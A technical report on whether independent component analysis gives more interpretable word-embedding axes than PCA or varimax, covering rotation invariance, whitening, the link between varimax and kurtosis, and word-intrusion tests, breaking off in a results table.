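# Measuring how interpretable the axes of an embedding are: ICA, PCA and varimax compared

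## Why the axes of an embedding are open to choice

An embedding is a list of numbers, learned from large amounts of text, that represents a token (a word or a fragment of one) or a longer text. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, traces the idea behind that training to linguists of the 1950s, who held that words which often occur in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings. Word2vec, the method that made embeddings popular in 2013, applies the idea by training a small neural network to predict the neighbours of each word in a text, so words that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings.

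A typical word2vec list has 300 numbers, so each word can be treated as a point in a space of 300 dimensions. An axis is one of the 300 directions along which the word has a value. Stacking the lists gives a matrix with one row per word and one column per axis. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) compares seven languages, using a matrix of 50,000 rows and 300 columns for each. Newer models such as BERT compute a new embedding for every occurrence of a word, so "bank" gets one list when it means a riverbank and another when it means a place that takes deposits. Each row then represents an occurrence of a word, and each column still represents an axis.

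Most uses of embeddings compare rows, usually by their cosine. The cosine of two rows is their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their vector lengths. A cosine near 1 means that the two words' vectors point in nearly the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles.

### Reading an axis from its top words

To interpret an axis, researchers read a column of the embedding instead of a row. Since 50,000 values are too many to take in, they sort the words by their value on the axis and look at the few at the top. *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability* (Park, Bak and Oh, 2017) takes the top five words and ignores their values on other axes. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2022) formally defines a word as among the top *k* of an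 axis if at most *k* words, itself included, have a value at least as high. It defines the bottom *k* in the same way with the order reversed.

Some lists are much easier to name than others. On one axis of ordinary word2vec embeddings, Park and colleagues found *mining, footballer, population, laps, settled*. After they changed the axes, one new axis had *paintings, portraits, painting, drawings, painter*. Yamagiwa and colleagues name each axis after its highest word, so the axis with *cars*, *car* and *ferrari* near the top becomes [cars]. *Ferrari* also has a large value on an axis named [italian], and they interpret the word as roughly the sum of [cars] and [italian].

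### What a rotation leaves unchanged

An embedding with two axes might place *cat* at (1, 0), *dog* at (0.9, 0.1), *car* at (0, 1) and *bus* at (0.1, 0.9). *Cat* and *dog* have the highest values on the first axis, and *car* and *bus* have the highest on the second, so most people would call the axes "animals" and "vehicles". Rotating all four points by 45 degrees about the origin moves a point (x, y) to ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).

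| Word | Axis 1, before | Axis 2, before | Axis 1, after | Axis 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| car | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| bus | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.57 | 0.71 |

All four words now have the same value on the second axis, so it does not separate them. It also has no top two words under Musil and Mareček's definition, because all four tie. The first axis has the animals at its positive end and the vehicles at its negative end. Yet *cat* is still 0.14 away from *dog*, 1.27 from *bus* and 1.41 from *car*, and the cosine between *dog* and *bus* is still 0.22. Nobody could tell from the distances and cosines alone which of the two pairs of axes was in use.

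The same holds in any number of dimensions. A rotation multiplies every embedding by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, that is, a matrix for which $QQ^\top = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. (Such matrices also include mirror images, which make no difference here.) For two embeddings $x$ and $y$, written as rows, the new dot product is

$$(xQ)(yQ)^\top = xQQ^\top y^\top = xy^\top,$$

which is the old one. The length of an embedding is the square root of its dot product with itself, and cosines and distances follow from lengths and dot products, so all of them survive. There is a great deal of freedom in this. With 300 axes a rotation has one independent angle for each pair of axes, or 44,850 in all.

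*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) compares the words *ultraviolet* and *light* on two sets of 300 axes. One set comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks axes by how much the words vary along them, and the other from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes whose values are as independent of one another as possible. Once the data are rescaled so that every axis has the same variance, the two sets differ only by a rotation, so the cosine is 0.485 on both. This cosine is a sum of 300 products, one per axis. On the ICA axes, a single product, from an axis labelled [spectrum], supplies 0.296 of it. On the PCA axes, no product is nearly as large, and the total comes from many small ones. Yamagiwa and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how typical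 such a concentration is.

Training does not settle the matter either. In its basic form, word2vec gives the probability of finding a context word $c$ near a target word $t$ as

$$p(c \mid t) = \frac{\exp(v_c \cdot u_t)}{\sum_{w} \exp(v_w \cdot u_t)},$$

where $u$ stands for the embeddings of target words, $v$ for a second set of embeddings that the method keeps for context words, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The embeddings enter only through dot products. Rotate both sets by the same matrix and every probability stays as it was, so the training text gives no reason to prefer one orientation to another. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, points out that the freedom is wider still. One can multiply the word embeddings by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in the context embeddings. Since most applications throw the context embeddings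 away and compare words with words, only a rotation (with, at most, a uniform change of scale) leaves the cosines alone.

Training starts from random numbers, so a second run on the same text can give entirely different columns. Zobnin shows that if two runs produce nearly the same similarities between words, their matrices differ by little more than a rotation. A meaning that someone worked out for column 17 may be gone after retraining, even though the new model is as good as the old one.

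*Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves the same kind of invariance for models that feed embeddings into a prediction layer, and concludes that interpretation should rest on predictive performance and structural relationships, not on coordinate values. This seems right for the columns that training happens to produce, but it does not rule out interpreting axes chosen by a stated rule. Rotating an embedding leaves the shape of its cloud of points unchanged, so a rule that depends only on that shape, such as PCA or ICA, can find the same axes before and after the rotation, up to their order and sign.

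Engineers already use this freedom for purposes unrelated to meaning. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) describes a method for compressing text embeddings that reduces the number of axes with PCA and then applies a random rotation. PCA tends to concentrate most of the variance in a few coordinates, which is a problem when the next step stores each coordinate separately at low precision. The rotation evens out the variance without changing distances. Rotation therefore matters to any procedure that handles coordinates one at a time, including reading the top words on each axis.

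### What "interpretable" means in these studies

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) surveys methods for explaining language models after training. It adopts a broad definition of interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms that a human can understand, and distinguishes three ways of checking an explanation. Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation in the setting it is meant for, such as a hospital. Human-grounded evaluation tests whether people find it useful, usually with a simpler task. Functionally-grounded evaluation tests whether it reflects what the model does.

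Work on the axes of embeddings mostly uses a narrower, human-grounded definition of interpretability. An axis counts as interpretable if its top words share a meaning that a judge can recognise. The judge may be a person or a language model. In a word-intrusion test, for instance, the judge has to spot a word that does not belong among the top words. Many studies replace the judge with a score that is expected to track whether the top words share a recognisable meaning.

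"Meaning" is used broadly here. Park and colleagues count an axis as meaningful although its top words (*that, which, when, where, but*) share a grammatical role rather than a topic. In embeddings trained mostly on news, Musil and Mareček found separate axes for years, basketball scores, percentages, and the surnames of famous people whose first name is David. The surnames follow a regular pattern, but a judge who does not know the people would see a list of unrelated names.

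The definition also ignores most of the axis, because it considers only five words out of 50,000. Yamagiwa and colleagues list the small share of the vocabulary used in their visual comparison of languages as a limitation. An axis could have animals at its top while its moderate values follow something else, such as how common a word is, and the top words alone would not reveal this. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) apply ICA to the token embeddings and internal activations of three language models and treat each label as a working hypothesis. When the highest-scoring examples leave the pattern unclear, their annotators also look at examples from the middle range, near zero and with the opposite sign. They then write sentences that should activate the component and nearly identical ones that should not. One component, which they labelled "after", scores −22.4 on that word in a sentence about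 going out to play after homework. Replacing the word with "when" changes the score to −1.0.

The minus sign in that example matters because the strong responses are at the negative end, so a list of the highest values would not have shown the component's meaning. ICA assigns the signs arbitrarily. The habit of reading top words comes from topic models, where a word's weight is a probability and cannot be negative, but Zobnin notes that both signs need attention in embeddings. The two ends of an axis need not be opposites in the ordinary sense. One axis that Park and colleagues print has *depends, depend, rely, focused, focuses* at one end and *on, upon, onto, again, until* at the other. Several of these words follow one another in running text, as in *depends on*.

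An axis can be readable without being one that a model uses. Suppose the next step in a model multiplies an embedding $x$ by a matrix $M$. Since $xM = (xQ)(Q^\top M)$ for any rotation $Q$, the model can do the same computation on rotated embeddings with a rotated matrix, so we can't tell from its output which axes a human would find easier to read. Musil and Mareček say they expect no change in performance from ICA, only a better view of what the embeddings contain. Liu and Han test usefulness separately from readability, by altering chosen components.

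### The claim and three possible explanations

This report examines the claim that ICA axes are more interpretable than PCA or varimax axes. Varimax is a rotation from factor analysis, a branch of statistics psychologists use to analyze questionnaires, and it looks for axes with a few large values and many small ones. Musil and Mareček argue that ICA axes are more interpretable than PCA axes and the original axes from training. Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that they are more interpretable than both PCA and varimax axes. Liu and Han compare ICA with PCA on the activations of current language models, and argue that an axis is more likely to be interpretable if its values depart from a bell curve, as ICA requires, than if they have a large variance.

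If the claim is true, distances cannot explain it, because they are the same on all of these axes when the versions of the embedding are rescaled equally. The explanation could be sparsity, the rotation itself, the choice of test, or some combination of these.

Sparsity here means values close to zero, not exact zeros. On a typical ICA axis most words lie near zero and a few lie far out, so the top words are clearly separated from the rest. This separation may be enough to make an axis interpretable, in which case any method that produced equally heavy-tailed axes would do equally well. Varimax pursues a similar goal. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) describes it as a rotation that preserves distances while encouraging an approximately sparse structure. Liu and Han suggest that heavy tails might help because the components with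 the heaviest tails in their data tend to respond to something local, such as a single token or a short phrase, which is easy to see in the top examples. They present this only as a correlation. If it holds, part of the advantage may come from how easily a judge can name a narrow pattern, which is different from how much of the embedding's meaning the axis captures.

The rotation explanation is that the cloud of words may have directions along which groups of related words stretch out, and that ICA may be better than other methods at finding them. Park and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions with five countries and five official positions, such as *minister* and *chairman*. Before their rotation the two groups lie at an angle to the axes, and afterwards each group lies along its own axis. This can only work if the cloud has such directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that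 ICA would have none to find in a perfectly round Gaussian cloud, which looks the same under every rotation. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), on a model that places images and captions in one space, therefore includes a statistical test for structure that depends on the rotation. If this explanation is right, ICA axes should still be more interpretable than other axes with equally heavy tails.

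The four-word example shows that the result can depend heavily on the test. A judge who reads only the positive ends of the axes finds two meanings, animals and vehicles, before the rotation but only one after it. A judge who reads both ends finds both meanings in either case. A test based on the top five words may also favor ICA, because it uses only the extremes of each axis, where ICA's criterion tends to produce a few very large values. If ICA's advantage comes from the test, it should shrink or disappear when the judge sees more words, reads the other end of the axis or scores the words differently.

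## Preparing the axes: PCA, varimax and ICA

To compare PCA, varimax and ICA, a researcher computes several sets of axes from one embedding matrix. The steps are to centre the data, whiten them, rotate them, choose a sign for each axis and order the axes. The three methods need to differ only in the rotation. If they also differ in another step, that step may explain a difference in their scores.

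### Centring and whitening

Let $X$ be the matrix of embeddings, with one row for each of the $n$ words and one column for each of the $d$ axes. Centring subtracts each column's mean from its entries, which moves the average word to the origin. Whitening then makes the axes uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) describes whitening as rotating the data onto their principal components, then dividing each component by its standard deviation.

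In symbols, the covariance matrix of the centred data is $\Sigma = X^\top X/n$, and one can always write it as $\Sigma = UD^2U^\top$. The columns of $U$ are the directions of the principal components, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds their standard deviations. The whitened data are

$$Z = XUD^{-1}.$$

To check this, $Z^\top Z/n = D^{-1}U^\top \Sigma U D^{-1} = I$, so every axis has variance 1 and no two axes correlate.

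Multiplying by $D^{-1}$ stretches the directions in which words vary little and shrinks those in which they vary a lot, so unlike a rotation, it changes distances and cosines. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that whitening word2vec embeddings lowered their average scores on two standard kinds of task. Accuracy on analogy questions (*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to what?) fell from 0.62 to 0.54, and correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.48 to 0.45. These tasks depend only on cosines, which rotations preserve, so no later rotation can recover the loss.

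Whitened data $Z$ stay white under any rotation. If $Y = ZR$ for an orthogonal matrix $R$, then $Y^\top Y/n = R^\top R = I$. Variances and correlations are therefore the same for every $R$, so a method that chooses between rotations has to use something else, such as the averages of third or fourth powers.

### The rotations

PCA adds no further rotation. Its axes are the columns of $Z$, so $R = I$.

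ZCA whitening (short for zero-phase component analysis) uses $R = U^\top$, which turns the data back towards their original orientation:

$$Y = XUD^{-1}U^\top = X\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

This is the whitened version of $X$ with the smallest total squared distance from $X$. Its axes are as close as possible to those produced by training, so it serves as a baseline for the effect of whitening alone.

Varimax belongs to a family of criteria that Crawford and Ferguson published in 1970. Each member chooses the rotation that minimises

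$$f_\kappa(Y) = (1-\kappa)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sum_{k\neq j} y_{ij}^2y_{ik}^2 \;+\; \kappa\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\neq i} y_{ik}^2y_{jk}^2 .$$

The first sum, the row term, is large when a word has sizeable values on several axes. The second, the column term, is large when many words have sizeable values on the same axis. The number $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Quartimax has $\kappa = 0$, varimax $\kappa = 1/n$, parsimax $\kappa = (d-1)/(n+d-2)$ and factor parsimony $\kappa = 1$. In a questionnaire study, the rows are questions and the columns are underlying traits, but Park and colleagues use words as the rows.

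*Tensor Methods in High Dimensional Data Analysis* (2024) describes ICA as a model in which each observation is a linear mixture of independent sources, and the task is to find the mixing matrix. Whitening the data first simplifies the task, because the mixing matrix is then a rotation. ICA chooses the rotation that makes the axes least Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, a sum of several independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) than the variables themselves are, so the least Gaussian axes are the best candidates for the unmixed sources.

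FastICA, the algorithm that Yamagiwa and colleagues use, measures departure from a Gaussian with a contrast function $G$. With their choice, $G(x) = \log\cosh x$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G(y_{ik}) - \mathbb{E}\,G(N)\right)^2,$$

where $N$ is a standard normal variable and $\mathbb{E}\,G(N) \approx 0.3746$. An axis scores highly if its average log-cosh lies far from this value in either direction.

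| Axes | Rotation of the whitened data $Z$ | What the rotation optimises |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | none ($R = I$) | nothing further |
| ZCA | $R = U^\top$ | closeness to the original embedding |
| Varimax | found numerically | small $f_\kappa$ with $\kappa = 1/n$ |
| ICA | found numerically | distance of each axis from a Gaussian |

### Varimax on whitened data is a form of ICA

The last two rows of the table look like different goals, one about simplicity and the other about independence. On whitened data they nearly coincide. To see why, write $S$ for the sum of the fourth powers of all values in $Y$:

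$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{d} y_{ik}^4 .$$

Squaring the sum of word $i$'s squared values gives $\lVert y_i\rVert^4$, the fourth power of its length. Expanding that square gives the word's products in the row term plus its fourth powers. Summed over all words, the row term is therefore $L - S$, where $L = \sum_i \lVert y_i\rVert^4$. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so $L$ is fixed.

The same step works for columns. On whitened data the squared values in each column add up to $n$, so the column term is $dn^2 - S$. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that $S$ is tiny compared with $dn^2$, which makes the column term almost constant. In their English embeddings, with 50,000 words and very heavy-tailed ICA axes, $S$ is still only about 0.3% of $dn^2$. They conclude that the choice of $\kappa$ hardly matters on whitened data.

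Adding the two terms gives a slightly stronger result:

$$f_\kappa(Y) = (1-\kappa)(L-S) + \kappa(dn^2-S) = \text{constant} - S .$$

Minimising the criterion means maximising $S$ for any value of $\kappa$. This explains why factor parsimony, which consists of the column term alone, scored the same as the other three rotations on whitened data in Yamagiwa and colleagues' experiments. Near-constancy cannot explain this result.

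The kurtosis of an axis with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average fourth power of its values. It is 3 for a normal distribution (excess kurtosis subtracts this 3) and higher for an axis on which most words lie near zero and a few lie far out. Since $S/n$ is the total kurtosis of all axes, varimax on whitened data finds the rotation that maximizes this total.

Chen and Rohe (2020), in *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, state this equivalence and note one difference between varimax and FastICA. An ICA contrast based on kurtosis squares the excess kurtosis of each axis, so it can reward tails that are lighter or heavier than a Gaussian's. Varimax adds the kurtosis values without squaring them, so it rewards only heavy tails. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) shows that a variant of varimax can solve the ICA problem if the sources have positive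 excess kurtosis (kurtosis above 3). Word embeddings seem to meet this condition, since Yamagiwa and colleagues found positive excess kurtosis on every ICA axis in all seven languages they studied.

A small example illustrates the two contrasts. Ten words are placed on two axes, with two words at $(\pm\sqrt5, 0)$, two at $(0, \pm\sqrt5)$ and the other six at the origin. These data are already white. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives the following values on each axis.

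| | Before rotation | After rotation | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation between the axes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average fourth power (kurtosis) | 5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Average log-cosh | 0.311 | 0.372 | 0.375 |

PCA cannot distinguish the two versions, because the variances are equal and the correlations are zero in both. Varimax selects the first, which has the higher kurtosis. Log-cosh ICA also selects the first, because its log-cosh value of 0.311 is much further from the normal value than the second's 0.372.

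The two methods can still produce different axes on real data, because they weigh extreme values differently. For large $x$, $\log\cosh x$ is close to $|x| - \log 2$, so moving a word from 10 to 20 on an axis roughly doubles its contribution. The same move multiplies its fourth power by 16. If one word among 50,000 has the value 40, it adds 51 to the kurtosis of the axis, compared with a total of 3 for a normal distribution, but less than 0.001 to the average log-cosh. A few unusual words could therefore attract a varimax axis while hardly affecting an ICA axis. This could happen in the English embeddings, where excess kurtosis on the ICA axes has a median of 30 but a mean of 130, so a minority of axes have extremely long tails.

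On whitened data, then, varimax and log-cosh ICA look for the same kind of axis, but they use different contrast functions and different algorithms to search for the maximum. This makes it harder to tell whether sparsity or rotation explains ICA's advantage. The same sum $S$ measures both how heavy the tails of the axes are and, through the row term, how far each word's values are concentrated on a few axes. Raising the total kurtosis of whitened data requires rotating them, and the rotation that raises it most is by definition the one with the sparsest rows, as approximately measured by the row term.

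### When varimax finds the factors behind the data

The search could still produce an axis with heavy tails by chance. Factor analysts have argued about a version of this problem since the 1930s. Louis Thurstone, one of the founders of the field, rotated his axes by hand until most values were close to zero, and claimed the result could reveal scientifically meaningful categories. Critics replied that the factors fit the data equally well after any rotation. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin proved that the data cannot determine where the axes should go if the underlying factors are Gaussian.

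Rohe and Zeng (2022), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, answer the critics by dropping the Gaussian assumption. They rely on James Clerk Maxwell's result that, among distributions with independent variables, only the Gaussian looks the same from every direction. If independent factors have any other distribution, the data therefore contains information about their axes.

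Rohe and Zeng model a table of observations whose expected value is $FBG^\top$. Each row of $F$ holds the hidden factor values for one row of the table, $G$ does the same for the columns, and $B$ describes how the two sets of factors relate. They show that the principal components of this expected table equal the centred factors after whitening and an unknown rotation, so PCA finds the space the factors span but not the factor axes within it. They then prove that the rotation with the highest expected varimax score undoes the unknown rotation, apart from the order and signs of the axes. The proof assumes that the rows of $F$ are independent draws from one distribution, and that the factors are independent of each other, with variance 1 and kurtosis above 3.

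The reason for the last condition is a short piece of algebra. Let the factors $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be independent with variance 1 and excess kurtosis $e_1, \dots, e_k$. Any axis is a mixture $\sum_j r_jf_j$ with $\sum_j r_j^2 = 1$, and its excess kurtosis is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j^4 e_j .$$

A factor that lies entirely on one axis contributes its full $e_j$ to the total. If a rotation divides it equally between two axes, each weight is $1/\sqrt2$, each fourth power is $1/4$, and the factor contributes half of $e_j$. When every $e_j$ is positive, the total is highest if each axis contains exactly one factor. When some $e_j$ is negative, varimax would spread that factor over several axes, because doing so raises the total. Squaring the kurtosis avoids this problem, so ICA can also handle light-tailed sources. According to *Tensor Methods in High Dimensional Data Analysis*, ICA can identify the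 rotation if at most one source is Gaussian.

Rohe and Zeng also connect the condition to Thurstone's practice of looking for values near zero. They prove that any variable with a finite fourth moment is heavy-tailed in their sense if it equals zero with a probability above 5/6 but below 1. The theorem requires exact zeros, which embeddings do not have, although an appendix discusses softer forms of sparsity. The converse is false, because a variable can have heavy tails without ever being exactly zero.

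Their main theorem extends the result from expected values to noisy tables. As the table grows, the estimate for every row converges to the true factor values if the factors' tails are not too heavy and the table contains enough information per row. They illustrate the method with citations among 22,688 academic journals. With 50 factors, statistics and probability journals shared an axis, and with 100 factors they had separate axes. This is a good sign that varimax can produce readable axes, but Rohe and Zeng judged the axes by their top journals and typical title words and did not run a blind test.

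Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, study how much data varimax needs when the number of factors $k$ grows with the sample size. For a fixed kurtosis above 3, they find that the number of rows must grow at least in proportion to $k^2$, and that this is enough up to a logarithmic factor. With 300 axes, $k^2$ is 90,000. Park and colleagues had 306,491 words, but Yamagiwa and colleagues had 50,000 per language. The result leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't set an exact minimum, but it suggests that 50,000 words may be too few to recover all 300 axes precisely. Yamagiwa and colleagues defend their sample size with a different ratio, $d/n = 0.006$, which they consider small enough to make chance structure unlikely. A small ratio supports the claim that the non-Gaussian shapes are real, but it doesn't show that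 a method has found their exact directions.

None of these theorems proves that word embeddings consist of independent factors. Words are not random draws from a population, and meanings such as "Italian" and "food" are unlikely to be independent. Rohe and Zeng stress that independence is sufficient but not necessary for their result, and they report that varimax works well with correlated factors in practice. The theorems do weaken one argument for ICA, that it estimates something real while varimax only makes a table easier to read, because both methods should find heavy-tailed independent factors if they exist.

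### Choices that can make a comparison unfair

ICA normally includes whitening, and varimax does not. Park and colleagues don't mention whitening their word vectors before rotating them. Rotating without whitening is common in factor analysis, where software often scales each principal component by its standard deviation first. Rohe and Zeng show why unequal scales can hurt. In their model, the principal components are the factors times an unknown rotation, which varimax can undo. If the components are also scaled unequally, a rotation generally can't undo both the scaling and the original rotation. A comparison of whitened ICA with unwhitened varimax therefore measures the combined effect of whitening and the contrast function.

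Without whitening, the choice of $\kappa$ also starts to matter. The squared values in a column no longer add up to $n$. If $c_k$ is their sum in column $k$, the criterion becomes

$$f_\kappa(Y) = \text{constant} + \kappa\sum_{k=1}^{d} c_k^2 - S .$$

The extra term is smallest when all columns have the same variance, so a larger $\kappa$ favours rotations that spread the variance evenly, even if the columns then have lighter tails. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that interpretability fell when $\kappa$ came close to 1. They also tried oblique versions, which let the axes correlate. Those change the cosines between words as well as the axes, and the correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.374 to 0.422.

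A rotation found on whitened data can also be used while keeping the original distances. Yamagiwa and colleagues do this by computing $XUR$, with the $R$ from ICA, which leaves out the division by $D$. The resulting axes may correlate again. Every method in the comparison should use the same version, with or without the division.

Rescaling rows is a less visible choice. R's standard varimax function rescales every row to length 1 before it looks for the rotation, unless the user turns this off. This gives every word the same total weight, whereas otherwise a word twice as far from the origin as another can count 16 times as much. Henry Kaiser, who invented varimax, recommended the rescaling at first and later advised against it. Rows can also be rescaled after the rotation. Yamagiwa and colleagues generally divide each embedding by its length before they select words. A word with the value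 8 on an axis and a length of 20 then scores 0.4, below a word with the value 6 and a length of 10, which scores 0.6. Dividing by length favours words that belong mainly to one axis, so a comparison should apply it to all methods or to none.

The sign of an axis can matter more than the choice of rotation. Varimax and ICA both leave it arbitrary, because $x^4$ and $\log\cosh x$ are the same for $x$ and $-x$. The usual remedy is to flip any axis whose skewness (for whitened data, the average cube of the values) is negative, so that the longer tail is at the positive end. Yamagiwa and colleagues describe this step for their ICA axes, and for PCA axes in the comparison of languages, but do not mention it for varimax. If they left the varimax signs as they were, a test that uses only the positive end would have used the shorter tail on perhaps half of the axes.

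Park and colleagues' results suggest how much reading the wrong end of an axis can lower its score. They scored each axis by how far a randomly chosen outside word lay from the top words, relative to the distances among the top words. Varimax scored 1.477 when they always read the positive end, and 2.004 when they chose the end whose top words had the larger absolute values. That gain of 0.53 is larger than any difference between their four orthogonal rotations, which scored from 1.300 to 1.596 at the positive end. Their rule for choosing the end serves the same purpose as using skewness. Varimax axes can also be very lopsided. In Rohe and Zeng's journal data, with 10 factors on each side, the median skewness was 8.1.

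The order of the axes doesn't affect an average over all of them, but it matters when a study shows or scores only the first few. PCA axes are usually sorted by variance, and Yamagiwa and colleagues sort ICA axes by skewness. The first ten ICA axes in their ordering are therefore the most skewed, while the first ten PCA axes tend to reflect broad properties such as word frequency. Sampling axes at random from each method avoids this problem.

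Researchers must also decide how often each word appears in the matrix. In experiments on a small English corpus, Yamagiwa and colleagues sampled 100,000 words in proportion to their frequency, which produced only 14,942 different words. They then added the most frequent of the remaining words to reach 30,000 different words in 115,058 rows. A word that makes up 1% of the text therefore takes up about 1,000 rows, while a rare word takes up one. Each row counts separately in $S$ and in the average log-cosh, so this weighting affects the mean, the whitening and the rotation. Yamagiwa and colleagues chose it after testing several options on analogy and similarity tasks, but they tested only ICA axes, so it may suit varimax less well. A fairer procedure would tune the weighting separately for each method or report results for several weightings.

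Varimax and ICA both depend on a numerical search, and stopping it early can leave the axes short of the best rotation. Yamagiwa and colleagues let FastICA run for up to 10,000 iterations with a very strict stopping rule, and they found that fewer iterations slightly lowered its scores. They give no corresponding settings for varimax. Because $f_\kappa = \text{constant} - S$, comparing $S$ for the varimax and ICA axes of the same whitened data is a quick check on the varimax search. If $S$ is larger for the ICA axes, the varimax search stopped before reaching its maximum, and the comparison was made with a poor varimax solution. Yamagiwa and colleagues plot the kurtosis of their ICA, PCA and original axes but leave out varimax, so their plot cannot rule this out.

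## Asking people or language models to find the intruder word

Word-intrusion tests assume that an outside word, the intruder, is easy to spot among top words that belong together. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues invented the test for topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). Topic models describe a document as a mixture of topics, and a topic as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. Researchers later adopted the test for embeddings.

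### The original test

Chang and colleagues took the five most probable words of a topic, added an intruder, shuffled the six words and asked people which one did not belong. Most people pick *apple* from *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, because the other words are all animals. The list *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire* has no common theme, so people tend to guess.

The intruder had to meet two conditions. It needed a low probability in the tested topic, so that it was unlikely to belong there. It also needed a high probability in some other topic, so that people could not reject it just for being rare. The score of a topic, or model precision, is the fraction of people who find the intruder:

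$$\mathrm{MP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}(i_s = \omega).$$

$S$ is the number of people, $i_s$ is the word that person $s$ picked, $\omega$ is the intruder, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when $i_s = \omega$ and 0 otherwise. Eight people judged each list. Someone guessing at random is right one time in six.

An axis that most readers could name can still score low if one of its top words doesn't fit the others. One topic from *New York Times* articles had the top words *committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis*. Seven of the eight people picked *taxis* as the intruder, so at most one person found the real one. The topic therefore scored no better than a random list would, even though its other four top words shared an obvious political meaning.

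Chang and colleagues also removed proper nouns from the texts because early trials had required too much encyclopedic knowledge. They told people to judge words by meaning, not by grammar or spelling. Both choices matter for embeddings because some axes correspond to surnames and others to grammatical words.

The main alternative is to have people rate each list, usually on a three-point scale. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes intrusion as a behavioural way to assess the same quality. Raters can be generous to a vague list, which is harder to do in an intrusion test because it has a right answer.

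### How the choice of intruder changes the difficulty

For embeddings, the top words of an axis replace a topic's most probable words. Other details vary between studies. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) tested embeddings in which each axis corresponds to an English word or a grammatical property. *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding* (Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot, 2024) tested two kinds of French embedding. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) returned to topic models, using articles on the philosophy of science. The most important study for ICA is *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intruder Test* (Musil and Mareček, 2024).

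| Study | Top words shown | Intruder's rank on the tested axis or topic | Intruder's rank elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 5 | low | high in another topic |
| Templeton | 4 | bottom 50% | no condition |
| Prouteau and colleagues (2024) | 3 | bottom 30% | top 10% of another axis |
| Musil and Mareček | 4 | no condition | top 10% of another axis |
| Prouteau and colleagues (2026) | 4 | bottom 50% | top 10% of another topic, similar frequency |

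Musil and Mareček's rule does not require the intruder to rank low on the tested axis. If the axes are independent, about one intruder in ten will also rank in the top 10% at the end being tested. Few of these will fit with the other words, since the top 10% of a 50,000-word vocabulary reaches down to the 5,000th word, but an occasional question will have no correct answer. Uncorrelated axes, such as those from PCA and ICA, limit the problem. The original word2vec axes can be correlated, so the overlap may be larger or smaller there. Chang and colleagues suspected a related problem when the topic model that usually predicted new documents best did worst on intrusion. They suggested that its intruders might have come from closely related topics.

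The same rule can also pick different kinds of words from different sets of axes. If 1% of words stand out at one end of an ICA axis and the rest lie near zero, nine in ten of the words in the top 10% are ordinary, so most intruders will have no strong connection to the axis they came from. On an axis with a normal distribution, every word in the top 10% lies at least 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Musil and Mareček do not report how similar the intruders were to the top words on each set of axes, so it is unclear which set had the easier questions.

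Prouteau and colleagues measured this kind of difference in their 2026 study. Five philosophy students each answered 330 questions about topics from six families of topic model. Although every question followed the same rule, the intruders were closer in meaning to the top words for some families than for others. Accuracy fell as this similarity rose. The correlation of −0.145 was statistically reliable but small, accounting for only about 2% of the variation between questions. Correcting for similarity lowered the best family's score by 1.35 percentage points and left the ranking of the families unchanged. If intruder similarity matters about as much for embeddings, it is unlikely to explain a gap of ten points or more between two sets of axes.

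A researcher can avoid most of the problem by drawing the intruders for every method from the same pool. A good pool would contain words that are near zero on the tested axis and about as frequent as its top words, so that a judge cannot use rarity as a clue. The same precaution applies to the distance ratio, which uses distances between words instead of a judge.

### What Musil and Mareček found

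Musil and Mareček trained 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings on a corpus of mostly news and parliamentary proceedings. They tested both ends of every axis, which gave 1,024 questions for each set of axes. Three people and the language model GPT-4 judged the raw axes (those that training produced) and the ICA axes. GPT-3.5, a smaller model, judged those and the PCA axes.

| Result, out of 1,024 ends | Raw axes | PCA | ICA |
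|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder found, average of three people | 317 (31%) | not tested | 426 (42%) |
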